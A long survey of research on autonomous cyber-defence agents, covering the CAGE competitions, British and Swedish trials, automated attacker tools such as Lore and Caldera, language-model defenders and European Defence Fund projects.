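### When does restoring a server pay?

Hicks and colleagues give typical reward values of −2 when a host is compromised, −1 for restoring a host and +0.1 for making no intervention. Suppose an agent estimates a probability *p* that an intruder controls a server. It can restore the server now, which removes any intruder, or it can wait one step, after which a scan will show whether an intruder is there, and restore the server then if necessary. For simplicity, assume that restoring works at once and that no new intruder arrives.

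Restoring now costs 1, and the agent earns 0.1 in the next step:

Restore = −1 + 0.1γ

Waiting earns 0.1 but risks the penalty of 2. In the next step the agent pays 1 with probability *p* and earns 0.1 otherwise:

Wait = 0.1 − 2*p* + γ(0.1 − 1.1*p*)

The server is clean from then on in both cases, so later rewards cancel out. Restoring is better when

*p* > 1.1 ÷ (2 + 1.1γ)

With γ at 0.99, the agent should restore when *p* is above about 36%. At *p* = 0.2, restoring is worth −0.90 and waiting −0.42, so the agent should wait. At *p* = 0.5, waiting is worth −1.35, so it should restore.

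Changing the penalties can change what the agent should do, even when its evidence about the intruder stays the same. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an early competition in which the defender lost 10 points for each step that an operational server was compromised. Using a penalty of 10 instead of 2 lowers the threshold to about 10%, so the agent with *p* = 0.2 should now restore. If the penalty stays at 2 but restoring loses the defender 5 points, the threshold rises to 72%.

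The quality of the alerts matters just as much. Suppose that one server in a hundred is compromised, that an intruder sets off an alert in 75% of steps, and that innocent activity sets one off in 1%. After a single alert, Bayes' rule gives

*p* = (0.01 × 0.75) ÷ (0.01 × 0.75 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.43

This is enough to justify restoring at the original penalties. If innocent activity sets off alerts in 3.3% of steps, *p* is only 0.19 and the agent should wait. An agent trained with the lower false-alert rate would restore far too often on a network with the higher one.

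Most trained agents use a neural network that takes in the observation and gives a probability for each action, without calculating *p*. Training usually uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The agent plays many simulated attacks, and PPO makes an action more likely if its results were better than a second network had predicted. PPO also limits the size of each change so that one lucky run does not drastically alter the agent's behaviour. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) describes a typical set-up, in which the agent trains for 500,000 steps in games of 200 steps each.

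Explicit probabilities can still help a defending agent. *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (2025) combines PPO with a particle filter, which keeps many guesses about the hidden state and gives more weight to those that fit the observations. The resulting agent beat the leading entry in CAGE 2, a well-known competition. But the researchers built their model of the network and attacker partly from the simulator's source code, and a defender facing a real attacker would have no equivalent information.

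### The CAGE challenges

CAGE, the Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation, is a series of public competitions run by The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), a collaboration between the defence laboratories of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. All the challenges use a simulator called CybORG. In the first two, in August 2021 and April 2022, entrants had to build an agent to defend a small company-style network, and in the third they had to build several agents to protect a network of drones, according to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023).

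Researchers still use CAGE 2 heavily. Its network has 13 hosts in three subnets, and the attacker has to move from the users' machines through the enterprise servers to reach an operational target. The defender observes 52 bits, four for each host (*Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence*, 2026), and chooses from 145 actions, most of which apply one kind of action to one host.

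The leading CAGE 2 entry, from Cardiff University, used PPO in a hierarchy, with a specialist policy for each of the simulator's attackers and a controller that picked between them. This worked well against those attackers. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) then tested it against versions of them that differed only in acting more slowly, as a human might. The controller picked the wrong specialist, and in the worst case the score fell by 1,982%.

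CAGE 4, released in February 2024, is harder to memorise because the number of machines changes from one episode to the next, with up to six servers and ten user machines in each security zone. Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, seven of whom work at Dstl, presented it as a test of teams of agents in *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*. Five defenders protect a military base that coordinates drone patrols. Each sees only its own part of the network, but they can send each other eight-bit messages. They can never remove the attacker completely, because it always keeps a foothold in a contractor's network that nobody defends.

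The rules in TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4* give each action a duration:

| Defender's action | Steps | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Automatic | Reports suspicious connections and processes |
| Analyse | 2 | Looks for malware on one host |
| Deploy decoy | 2 | Sets up a fake service that legitimate users never visit |
| Remove | 3 | Stops processes that Monitor has flagged |
| Restore | 5 | Returns a host to a known good state, during which its users cannot work |
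| Block or allow traffic | 1 | Closes or opens the connection to another zone |

The defenders start at zero and can only lose points. They lose points when simulated users cannot work or reach a service, and when the attacker disrupts a host. In quiet periods, they lose 1 to 3 points for most of these failures. During a mission, they lose 10 points for each piece of failed work or successful attack in the zone that runs it. A good defender therefore has to change how readily it restores hosts as the mission changes. The final score is the average over 100 episodes of 500 steps.

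Two CAGE 4 defenders with public code have become the standard for comparison. KEEP, from the company Cybermonic, represents the network as a graph of connected machines, files and ports, and scored −193.68 on the competition's leaderboard. H-MARL Expert has a top-level policy that delegates to specialist policies, and its developers report a score of −129.53.

Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, reproduced both scores and then examined what went into them. The simulator deducts a point for every Restore order. This penalty is missing from the published reward tables and accounts for 41% of KEEP's losses. The simulator also ignores any order sent to an agent that is still busy with its last action, but it still deducts the point if the order was a Restore. A simple rule-based defender chose the right machine to restore 65% of the time, compared with 46% for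 KEEP, and recovered more machines. It still finished 333 points behind KEEP when it sent orders to busy agents, almost entirely because of this penalty.

Luck affects the scores too. Two identical copies of a policy differed by up to 14.9 points on the same set of networks, while only 4.65 points separated first and second place on the leaderboard. KEEP and H-MARL Expert also did much worse when Rice and colleagues made the standard attacker quicker to take full control of machines and more likely to disrupt them. KEEP's average score fell from −187 to −1,116 and H-MARL Expert's from −136 to −843. H-MARL Expert stayed ahead after this one change, but the size of a score gives little idea of how well a defender would do against a different attacker.

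### Britain's programme

Dstl's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme produced four training environments. Yawning Titan is a fast, abstract simulator for trying out ideas. PrimAITE is more detailed and includes patterns of normal activity and the information that machines need to exchange. Imaginary Yak, which is not public, runs on containers and virtual machines, so the agent works with real software on imitation computers. PalisAIDE is the most realistic and includes physical hardware.

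Frazer-Nash and its partners reported in 2024 on six of the programme's projects. In about half the cases in a simple PrimAITE scenario, a PPO agent beat a set of rules written with an experienced human defender. The agent's advantage was clearer when the researchers gave the defender new actions. The agent soon reached near-perfect performance, while rewriting the rules would have taken too much work even for this small problem.

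Another project simulated the system that controls a ship's propulsion and chilled water. Single agents rarely won, but teams of agents found winning strategies more than 95% of the time, even when they saw only three-quarters of the alerts. The teams also divided the work without being told to, with one agent mostly containing infections and another mostly removing them.

Most of the projects had trained their agents on five or fewer network layouts or attackers, and the agents had learned those cases too closely. To address this, one team used GPT-4 to generate 80 networks, which human specialists checked for realism. Agents that trained on more of these layouts did better on layouts they had never seen. In separate early results, agents trained on nine machines won 88% of their games on a network of 50. Frazer-Nash and its partners treated that result as provisional and put the largest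 network their trained agents had successfully defended at about twenty machines, whereas real networks can have thousands.

The programme's best evidence from hardware comes from a test of VIRA, an agent meant to give first aid to a system when no specialist is present. The researchers ran VIRA on a physical testbed with sensors, a robot, laptops and servers, and attacked the testbed. VIRA blocked the specific connections that the attacker was using, much as a human defender might have done. The test shows that a trained agent can work on real machines, but it covered only a few stages of one attack and did not measure how much performance the agent lost outside the simulator.

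### From simulation to a working network

Hicks and colleagues divide the gap between simulation and reality into two parts. The first is that machines, users and attackers in the simulated network may not behave like real ones. The second comes from how designers turn the problem into observations, actions, time steps and rewards. In a simulator, for example, the agent might observe directly that a host is compromised, although no monitoring tool could detect this reliably. In many simulators, the attacker and defender also take turns, whereas real attackers don't wait for the defender to act.

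Early results on closing this gap were encouraging. *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Li, 2023) reported on a Canadian defence system that automatically generates a simulator from an emulated network, one built from virtual machines. Agents trained in the simulator transferred fully to the emulated network, but the simulator was a copy of that network, which is about the easiest case for transfer. The British programme also moved an agent from PrimAITE to PalisAIDE, which Hicks and colleagues describe as a partial success that took a great deal of engineering.

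Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) report a much harder test in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*. They trained agents in a simulator and then ran them on Crate, the Swedish Defence Research Agency's cyber range. The network had 37 virtual machines, ordinary monitoring software and simulated employees who sent emails and opened files. An automated attacker had two hours to break in. The defender checked for new alerts every 30 seconds and could respond by shutting down a machine or cutting it off from other parts of the network.

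The researchers compared two trained agents, a simple rule that responded to every alert, a defender that did nothing, and five people with experience of reading logs. One of the trained agents had learned with false and missing alerts added to its simulator at a rate of 1%. These are the average scores with simulated employees present, where numbers closer to zero are better:

| Defender | Wide-ranging attacker | Attacker on a direct path |
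|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −10,875 | −2,883 |
| Simple rule | −12,157 | −9,525 |
| Trained without false alerts | −14,270 | −13,205 |
| Trained with false alerts | −8,597 | −5,812 |
| Humans | −2,875 | −2,956 |

Nyberg and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can beat a hand-written rule. Their agent trained with false alerts did so, but the other trained agent did worse than the rule in every condition. That second agent stopped the attacker more thoroughly than any other defender when no employees were present, but it shut down so many machines that the shutdowns did more harm than the attack. Doing nothing worked better than every automated defender against the attacker that took a direct path.

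The worked example suggests that this is because an agent trained only on perfect alerts treats each one as near-certain proof of an attack, while ordinary employees set off false alerts at an average rate of 3.3% per step for each type of attack. Adding even a 1% error rate to the simulator cut the total penalty by 40% against one attacker and 56% against the other. The scores also depend on how heavily the designers penalise downtime. Against the direct attacker, they would have to weight attack damage roughly 30% more heavily before any of the automated defenders was worth using.

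The comparison with humans is weaker because only two or three people faced each attacker. Still, the humans beat the best agent by a wide margin, mainly because they recognised false alarms. The network was also emulated, so the test left out faults and delays in physical equipment.

The format of the logs can also cause errors. In *ARENA*, Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) replayed the same ransomware attack in three log formats. Their simpler agent, which followed fixed rules, detected all five malicious stages every time, but in one format it traced only 60% of them to the right program, compared with 100% in the other two. That format recorded a program and its network connection in separate rows, which the agent did not join. A second agent that joined them did not have this problem. The fault is easy to fix once someone notices it, but a test that only counted detections would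 have missed it, and on a vehicle the agent might have stopped the wrong program.

Some researchers are trying to make agents less dependent on one network. The Swedish agents, like KEEP, read the network as a graph, so they don't need retraining when machines join or leave. Removing a few machines made no significant difference to their scores on Crate. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* also gives the agent a fixed-length list of actions, whatever the size of the network. These designs help with changes of layout, but less with unfamiliar attackers or noisy alerts, which hurt performance most in the tests above. Rice and colleagues know of no defender in everyday use whose responses come from reinforcement learning.

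### Language models as defenders

A language-model agent uses a large language model to make its decisions. The model has already learned a good deal about computer security from text, so the agent needs no simulator to get started. Castro, Campbell and colleagues built one for CAGE 4 and describe it in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025). It has the parts such agents usually have.

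A translator program turns the simulator's numbers into a short written report. The report lists the agent's name, the phase of the mission, the last action and whether it worked, messages from other defenders, and any suspicious activity. Fixed instructions give the model the role of a cybersecurity expert, define the available actions and provide examples. The model replies with an action and a reason. Another program checks the format of the reply and passes the action to the simulator. If the reply is invalid, no action is taken for that step. The model receives only the latest report at each step, so it has no record of earlier steps beyond the last action.

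The trained agents scored much higher than the language models. Across several attackers, a team based on KEEP averaged −493, while a team using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini averaged −2,547. Against an attacker that concentrated on disrupting services, the language-model team did worse than no defence. Castro and colleagues studied the agents' choice of actions in a different trial, where one agent running OpenAI's o3-mini worked alongside four KEEP agents. The o3-mini agent favoured decoys and analysis and avoided restoring machines, possibly because its instructions included a warning that this would interrupt users. It also sometimes misidentified which defender had sent a message.

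This comparison is rather unfair because KEEP had trained on the scoring system, while Castro and colleagues deliberately left it out of the language model's instructions. They also ran only two episodes per experiment, and GPT-4o-mini was a small model even then. The result is therefore poor evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

Models adapted to the task have done better. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025) describes a small model with extra training on incident response, which looks up relevant information and compares possible plans before acting. It performed about as well as PPO agents trained separately for each incident, and recovered up to 22% faster than leading general-purpose models. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) describes a model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers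 adjusted during training). It uses logs to estimate what the attacker is doing, predicts the effect of each response, and revises its estimate when the outcome differs from the prediction. It recovered up to 23% faster than leading models.

The second system comes close to the planning the AICA group wanted. But the researchers tested it on logs of past incidents, which cannot show how an attacker would have reacted to its choices. Neither result can be compared with a CAGE 4 score.

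### What each kind of agent costs aboard a vehicle

Castro and colleagues found that the trained team chose actions about 104 times faster than the language model, taking 45 seconds per experiment against 4,705. Each experiment had two episodes and five defenders, so the language model took about one second per decision and the trained policy about a hundredth of a second. A second is acceptable for many purposes. The Swedish agents looked for alerts only every 30 seconds, and the agent in the AICA scenario waited almost ten seconds for advice. But a second is too slow if malware has to be stopped before its next command. The language model, GPT-4o-mini, also ran on OpenAI's servers, which a vehicle without a radio link cannot reach.

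The language model would therefore have to run on board, where memory and power are limited. A policy network with two layers of 256 units, 52 inputs and 145 actions has about 117,000 parameters and needs less than half a megabyte. A model with 14 billion parameters needs about 28 gigabytes at the usual precision, or around 7 with heavy compression. That fits on a good desktop computer, and the 2026 system runs on commodity hardware, but it is a lot to add to an armoured vehicle's steering computer. Nyberg and colleagues ran their trained agents on an ordinary Intel processor without a separate graphics card.

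The trained policy also takes a lot of work before the mission. Someone has to build a simulator, train the agent and check the result, and may have to repeat much of this for a new vehicle or attacker. Results also vary between training runs. When Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP three times with different random starting points, the final scores ranged from −317 to −190. Operators can change a language model's strategy by rewriting its instructions, but this too has unexpected effects. In trials by Castro and colleagues, adding examples and an expert role to GPT-4o-mini's instructions lowered its average score from −2,888 to −3,810.

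Predictability is hard to judge for both trained policies and language models. A trained policy that always takes its highest-rated action responds the same way to the same input, which helps with testing and certification. But it is hard to tell from the policy's neural network what it will do in a new situation. Nyberg and colleagues tried to copy one of their agents into a readable decision tree, and the tree did not fully capture the agent's policy. A language model outputs a reason for each action, which an investigator can read afterwards. However, that reason may be based on a misread message, and designers often add some randomness to how the words are selected, so the same report can lead to different actions.

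A language model can also be used mainly to help train a smaller agent. *Ask the Expert* (2026) uses a model's advice to adjust the rewards while a PPO agent trains on the first two CAGE challenges. Since the advice works through the rewards, the vehicle should need to carry only the small trained policy. In *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (2025), similar guidance let a CAGE 2 agent settle on a good policy about 4,500 episodes sooner. That system also uses the language model to rule out some actions as the agent chooses, so keeping this feature in the field would still require the larger computer.

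## Automated attackers built to train and test the defenders

A defending agent that learns by trial and error needs an attacker to train against. In a simulator without one, restoring a server loses the agent a point and prevents nothing, so the agent learns never to act. The attacker's behaviour also affects what the agent learns. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* reports that, among the entries to the CAGE 2 competition, the defender's strategy varied with the attacker it faced.

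Testing a defender also requires a working attacker. During the Swedish experiments on the Crate range, a fault left the automated attacker doing little or nothing for several rounds. Nyberg and colleagues at first assumed their defenders were blocking it. They found the fault only when they ran a defender that did nothing and it scored well. After that, they started each day by letting the attacker run unopposed to check that it still worked.

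### Scripts, planners, learned attackers and language models

The simplest attacker follows a fixed script. *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2026) describes two standard attackers in CAGE 2 that work in roughly this way. One uses prior knowledge of the network's layout to head straight for the operational server. The other takes over every machine in one subnet before moving to the next. Castro and colleagues call the attackers in the CAGE 4 simulator "limited, finite-state" agents, meaning they move between a few preset conditions.

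Scripted attacks are easy to run and repeat, which helps researchers compare defenders, but a defender can learn the script. Mixing two scripts makes an attacker somewhat less predictable. In *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, the training attacker switches at random between two sets of target machines. Scripts can also run on real software. According to *AttackMate* (2026), the Austrian Institute of Technology's tool leaves traces in system logs that resemble a human attacker's more closely than standard tools' traces do. A defender trained on only one tool's traces may learn to recognise the tool and miss a person carrying out the same attack.

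A rule-based planner has a set of actions, each with conditions attached. After every step, it checks which actions are now possible and picks one. Caldera, a widely used open-source tool from the American non-profit MITRE, works this way. A planner can operate in a network that nobody described to it beforehand, but it can take only the actions its rules allow.

A learned attacker earns a reward for reaching its target, usually with a deduction for each step, and finds a route by trial and error. It can train on an undefended network or against a defender that is learning at the same time.

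A language-model attacker receives a written account of what it has found so far, proposes the next step and calls software tools to carry it out. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (2025), a survey of such systems, includes designs that divide scanning, breaking in and gaining higher privileges among several agents. In *An Empirical Study of Automated Adversary Emulators*, Holm and Helgeson of the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) note that these attackers need neither a large collection of rules nor a cyber range to generate training data. They left language-model tools out of their comparison because the ones they considered relied on a human operator. That reason quickly became outdated, as the US Army Cyber Institute dates the first documented autonomous attack to September 2025.

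Language models are slow, which makes them better suited to testing defenders than to training them. A typical CAGE 2 defender trains for 500,000 steps. Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023) measured about 3 milliseconds of simulator time per step, or 26 minutes for the whole run, in *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, a joint study by the Alan Turing Institute's security centre and Georgetown University's CSET. A language-model attacker that took one second per decision, roughly what GPT-4o-mini took as a defender in CAGE 4, would add almost six days. Running many games in parallel would shorten this but cost more.

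### Training each side against the other

An invented example shows why training a defender against one attacker isn't enough. The defender can concentrate on the main server or on the users' machines, and the attacker can take a direct path or wander. The numbers are the points the defender loses.

| Defender concentrates on | Direct attacker | Wandering attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Main server | 10 | 60 |
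| Users' machines | 40 | 20 |

A defender that trains only against the direct attacker learns to guard the server and loses 10. If the attacker then trains against this defender, it learns to wander, and the loss rises to 60. The defender retrains, guards the users' machines and loses 20. The attacker goes back to the direct path, and the loss is 40. If each side trains only against the other's latest version, they can repeat this cycle forever.

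The double-oracle method avoids the circle by keeping every earlier policy. It fills in a table like the one above and calculates the equilibrium, which is a mix of policies for each side. Neither side can gain by changing its mix alone. Each side then trains a new policy against the other's mix. If the new policy does better than the existing ones, the method adds it to the table and repeats the calculation.

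In the example, let *q* be the probability that the defender guards the server. The two attackers do equally well when

10*q* + 40(1 − *q*) = 60*q* + 20(1 − *q*)

This gives *q* = 2/7 and an expected loss of about 31 against either attacker. The defender trained only against the direct attacker had a much lower loss of 10, but only until the attacker changed its approach.

*A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) explains that the procedure would reach the equilibrium of the whole game if each side could always find its best possible reply. Finding that reply is not feasible on a realistic network. In the game that *CyGym* (2025) studies, a single move can involve any subset of the devices, and a network of 37 machines, as in the Swedish trial, has about 137 billion subsets. Both papers therefore use reinforcement learning to find a good reply instead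 of the best one. As a result, the attacker may never find the defender's worst weakness, which makes the defender look safer than it is.

Britain's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme trained populations of attackers and defenders together. The defenders had time to place decoys before the attackers could move, and the attackers earned rewards for reading or stealing files. The attackers learned to explore the network and gain access to machines while competing against trained defenders. This work also produced the programme's finding that more varied layouts improve a defender. The researchers tested all those defenders against the same attackers, so the finding is not evidence that joint training helps.

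KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm has a similar aim. Its *Self learning systems for cyber defense* describes a project that uses reinforcement learning, game theory and genetic algorithms (which imitate natural selection) to develop strategies for simulated attackers and defenders.

### What a defender misses when its attackers are weak

The clearest test of a defender against an unfamiliar learned attacker also comes from KTH. Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues (2026), in *The MAL Simulator*, trained an attacker on 15 variants of a simulated network and tested it on 15 others. They compared it with an attacker that moved at random and with two standard search methods. Breadth-first search tries all the nearby steps before going further, and depth-first search follows one path as far as it leads. The average scores, where numbers closer to zero are better for the attacker, were:

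| Attacker | Score on new networks |
|---|---|
| Depth-first search | −797 |
| Random | −736 |
| Breadth-first search | −717 |
| Learned | −301 |

The learned attacker scored −288 on the networks it had trained on and did almost as well on new ones, so it seems to have learned something general about which steps lead to valuable data.

The KTH researchers then tested the learned attacker on defenders that had trained for two million steps, but only against the random and search-based attackers. Every defender did significantly worse than before, much as the leading CAGE defenders did when researchers altered their familiar attackers. The learned attacker moved faster than the others and seemed to favour routes through software flaws, which took less time and produced fewer visible signs. The search-based attackers didn't favour these routes, so the defenders had rarely needed to stop an attacker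 that concentrated on them. The result is good evidence that defenders do worse against an unfamiliar attacker, but because neither side had trained against the other, it doesn't measure how much joint training would have helped.

Weak attackers can also make an easy trick look like skill. When the simulator gave perfect alerts, the trained defender scored −6,501 and a simple hand-written rule scored −6,147, compared with −81,009 for doing nothing. Both did this by switching off the attacker's starting machine almost at once. The researchers then gave each observable attack step a 1% chance per round of being falsely reported or missed. This produced about three false reports per round, and both defenders' scores fell to about −62,000.

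The defenders could not use this trick on the Crate range. The researchers had meant to let them monitor the attacker's first machine there too, but mistakenly ran it without monitoring software. The defenders could neither see the machine nor shut it down, so the attacker always kept a foothold. Nyberg and colleagues also found that the choice between two attacker settings affected every defender's score more than any other factor they varied, including whether simulated employees were present.

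### Lore, the Swedish attacker

FOI built Lore, the automated attacker in the Crate trial, for cyber defence exercises and for training systems that detect intrusions. Lore can use about 6,000 publicly available techniques, but its own code is not public. Rules determine which actions are possible at each point, and machine-learning models rank them. FOI trained these models on labelled examples. It has described collecting enough experience for reinforcement learning as a "daunting task", even with its own cyber range.

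Holm and Helgeson compared Lore with three open-source tools in late 2024. They used a network of 56 virtual machines in eight segments, some of which an attacker could reach only by way of others. Each tool began with access to one workstation, as either an ordinary user or an administrator, and then ran for six hours without human help. The researchers completed 283 of these tests. The averages were:

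| Tool | Machines found, of 56 | Machines taken over, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Lore | 56 | 53 |
| Caldera | 15 | 4 |
| Infection Monkey | 13 | 0 |
| Deep Exploit | 0 | 0 |

Lore took over almost every machine within about three hours, wherever it started. Caldera succeeded only when it began with administrator rights over the Windows workstations. Lore's rules contributed far more to its success than machine learning did, because they made the necessary combinations of actions possible.

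The tests behind these figures favoured Lore. FOI built both the tool and the test network, which resembled networks Lore had encountered before, and the researchers had added machines with exploitable flaws. There was no antivirus program or other active defence to stop the attack. Lore also set off about 10,000 high-priority alerts per test, slightly more than any of the other tools. Holm and Helgeson acknowledge the bias towards their own tool and plan to test Lore on public hacking challenges.

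Lore does much worse against an active defence. In the later Crate trial, Lore on its wide-ranging setting caused 11,020 points of damage with no defender or simulated employees on the network. The strictest trained defender cut this to 918 but caused a lot of downtime.

Lore is too slow to train such a defender directly. The Crate defenders made at most one decision every 30 seconds, so the two million steps they needed would have taken almost two years on one copy of the range. The researchers therefore trained them in a simulator and used Lore only for the test. The Swedish Civil Contingencies Agency funded the work, according to KTH's *Automated Cyber Attack & Defense Logs from ADS-24/Crate*. Experts at the Swedish Defence Materiel Administration wrote the test scenario, a fictional system for aircraft maintenance and spare parts.

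### Simulated break-ins and real ones

When KTH's trained attacker tries to break into a machine, the simulator draws a random number to decide whether the attempt succeeds and, if it does, marks a point on a graph as compromised. The attacker's policy ranks possible steps by their likely usefulness and contains no code that could break into anything. Lore runs real attack tools against real operating systems, on virtual machines inside an isolated range. Other laboratories' attackers fall between these two.

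The most abstract attackers include those in Yawning Titan, a British simulator whose actions "do not map to realistic ones", according to the review *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023). Odin, another British project, aimed for more realistic behaviour. Its researchers had found that defenders learned the habits of hand-coded attackers too closely, and that those attackers had to be rewritten whenever the network changed. They worked with a national telecoms provider's security teams to design rewards for stealth, effort and persistence. In simulation, the resulting attacker could discover networks, examine systems and exploit them. On a network of ten machines, training reduced its invalid actions and the steps it needed to reach its target. The project built the attacker to train defenders, but had not yet used it for this by 2024.

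Stealing data is harder than reaching a machine, because the attacker also has to get the data out. In *Catch Me If You Can* (2023), an attacker trained by machine learning had to find data on a server in a simulated local network and send it to a machine on the internet. The best version succeeded in almost 70% of its attempts.

*NASimEmu* (2023), funded by the Czech Science Foundation, combines a simulator with a matching network of virtual machines. Each simulated attack action corresponds to a module in a standard penetration-testing toolkit, so the attacker can learn quickly in the simulator and then try the same actions on real software. The attacker can also train on several networks of different sizes and shapes, which makes it less likely to memorise one of them. *CyGIL* (2021), built by Canadian defence researchers, uses no simulator and trains attackers directly on virtual machines.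 Its example networks had only four and nine hosts.

*Adaptive Strategy Learning for Offensive Cyber Agents* (Landolt, 2025) is a Swiss master's thesis in which several automated attackers learn together, using ordinary software tools and reading the tools' text output. The project partner was the Cyber-Defence Campus of the Swiss defence procurement agency. In the Netherlands, Bakker's master's thesis at the University of Twente extended an existing framework for automated attackers. Tests on a cyber range showed a measurable improvement over related automation.

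Belgium is paying for automated attackers mainly to train people. *Automated red teaming for cyber range-based training*, from cylab.be, describes a defence-funded project for staff who operate command systems and weapon platforms as well as office networks. The project is due to run from August 2024 to August 2028.

A simulated attacker that only updates a graph can teach a defender when to isolate a server, but it can't reveal that a monitoring program fails to record the attack. On the Crate range, one type of attack step never produced a matching alert because of a technical error that the simulator had not represented. An attacker that works on real machines can expose such faults, but because its attacks are real, it could also do harm outside the range.

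### Can defenders be built without attackers?

Lohn and colleagues asked in 2023 whether anyone could build capable defending agents without also building attacking ones, and recommended research to settle the question.

The CAGE competitions used simple attackers that followed a planned playbook, and Lohn and colleagues argued that more realistic training might need more intelligent ones. They also warned that a capable attacking agent could cause significant harm if someone stole or leaked it. They thought it unclear whether highly intelligent attackers or defenders would win a contest between them, and suggested that building both might be wise only if there were reason to expect the defenders to win. They proposed looking for ways to weaken the attackers without making the defenders worse, and tightly controlling the spread of agents and know-how.

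Controlling attacking agents is difficult because the same environments can train both attackers and defenders. By 2023 all the major environments, including those designed for defence, could train attackers. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) mentions work that used CybORG, the simulator behind the CAGE competitions, to train a better attacker. Conversely, Apple adapted an attack-oriented simulator from Microsoft for defence, and *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023) added learning defenders to the same simulator. A laboratory that publishes an environment for training defenders may therefore give others the means to train attackers, even if it has built none itself.

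Later work suggests that training and testing a defender place different requirements on the automated attacker. The Swedish defenders trained only against simple simulated attackers, yet one of them beat the hand-written rule against Lore, which it had not faced before. A defender can therefore learn something useful without training against an attacker that works on real machines. Language-model defenders need no practice against an attacker, but Castro and colleagues still needed simulated attackers to measure how well theirs worked.

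Recorded attacks can replace a live attacker for some purposes. KTH published the logs from its Crate trial, and Nyberg and colleagues suggest that such data could be used for a defender's initial training. A recording can test whether the defender notices an attack, but the recorded attacker can't respond to what the defender does. Publishing logs also weakens the protection gained by keeping an attacker's code secret. Lore's code is closed, but Holm and Helgeson say that others could reproduce its behaviour in a given scenario from the logs it creates.

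The case for an attacker that acts on real machines is therefore strongest at the testing stage, where it can be kept inside an isolated range and a human team could do some of the same work. For training, the proposal to limit the attacker's abilities looks workable, because a simulated attacker can choose its steps skilfully without being able to carry them out on real machines. The KTH experiment still gives a reason to make the simulated attacker skilful, since defenders trained only against simple attackers did badly against the learned one.

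## The European Defence Fund's cyber agent projects

Most of the agents described so far defended simulated networks or a laboratory's own cyber range. The European Defence Fund (EDF) pays groups of companies and institutes to build prototypes that armed forces could deploy. The fund has nearly €7.3 billion for 2021 to 2027, according to the European Commission's *From AI to Quantum* (2025). The four projects closest to the subject, EU-GUARDIAN, AInception, AIDA and STRATUS, account for under €70 million of that. AIDA is the largest.

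### From a call to a signed grant

The European Commission first publishes a topic, which sets out what applicants must do, what they should do and how much money is available. For AIDA's topic, "Deployable Autonomous AI Agent", the Commission offered €26 million and expected to fund one proposal. Applicants had to carry out studies, design an agent, build a system prototype and test it. Qualification and certification, the formal steps that show a product meets its requirements and complies with regulations, were optional. The Commission's factsheet, *AIDA* (2024), lists only the four compulsory activities, so an air force that wants to fly with an AIDA agent will probably have to arrange certification after the project ends.

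Governments influence the projects by setting requirements and sometimes by taking part. Proposals for AIDA's topic had to follow capability requirements agreed by a group of EU member states or Norway. For a 2025 topic on cyber operations, the Austrian defence ministry, BMLV (2025), drew up requirements for Austrian organisations that hoped to join a bid. The ministry named AI for cyber defence and wargaming for mission planning among the key technologies. Romania's defence ministry takes part directly in AIDA.

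The European Commission announced the winners of its 2023 calls, including AIDA, in May 2024, in *Commission invests over €1 billion in 54 ambitious defence industrial projects* (2024), and published the *Adopted EDF-2023 Award Decisions* (2024) that November. AIDA started on 1 December, a little over six months after its selection. The project factsheets come from the selection stage. According to a note in the Commission's *Result of EDF 2022 calls for proposals* (2023), such factsheets describe proposals invited to prepare a grant agreement and do not bind the Commission. The work AIDA's partners finally agreed to do may therefore differ somewhat from the public description.

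The fund can pay the full cost of research but often pays only part of the cost of development. AIDA has an estimated cost of €32,453,332, of which the EU covers 80%. The partners or their governments have to pay the other €6.5 million.

Under the 2021 regulation that established the fund, participants own the results they produce with research grants, and the EU claims no intellectual property from development projects such as AIDA. Companies can build what they have learned into their own products. The partners in AInception, an earlier project, planned to do this with some of their tools, according to AIT's *AI Framework for Improving Cyber Defence Operations*. A ministry that wants the finished software may therefore have to buy or license it from several companies.

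### EU-GUARDIAN and AInception

The fund's work on automated response goes back to its 2021 calls for proposals. The European Commission wanted to help security teams that had too many false alarms and too few analysts, and that faced attacks that could develop too fast for a person to follow. Some teams already used playbooks, which are preset responses such as disabling a user account or changing a firewall. The Commission asked whether AI could adapt these responses to the wider situation.

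Applicants had to study the organisations that would use the AI and develop techniques to help their analysts. They could also choose to explore AI as a decision-maker with "limited authority". Such a system would work out how an incident and each possible response would affect a military mission. It could then "potentially select and execute a response option if permitted". The Commission left it to the projects to examine which decisions people should delegate to AI.

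This call led to EU-GUARDIAN, in which the Spanish defence company Indra coordinates ten organisations, including Airbus, Leonardo and the Bulgarian Defence Institute. The European Commission's *EU-GUARDIAN* (2022) gives a duration of 36 months and a cost of €13.45 million, which the EU pays in full. The aim is an AI system that "operates and automates larger parts of incident management and cyber defence processes". The listed activities end with design, so the project was not meant to produce a system ready for deployment. Indra expected the first proofs of concept in late 2025.

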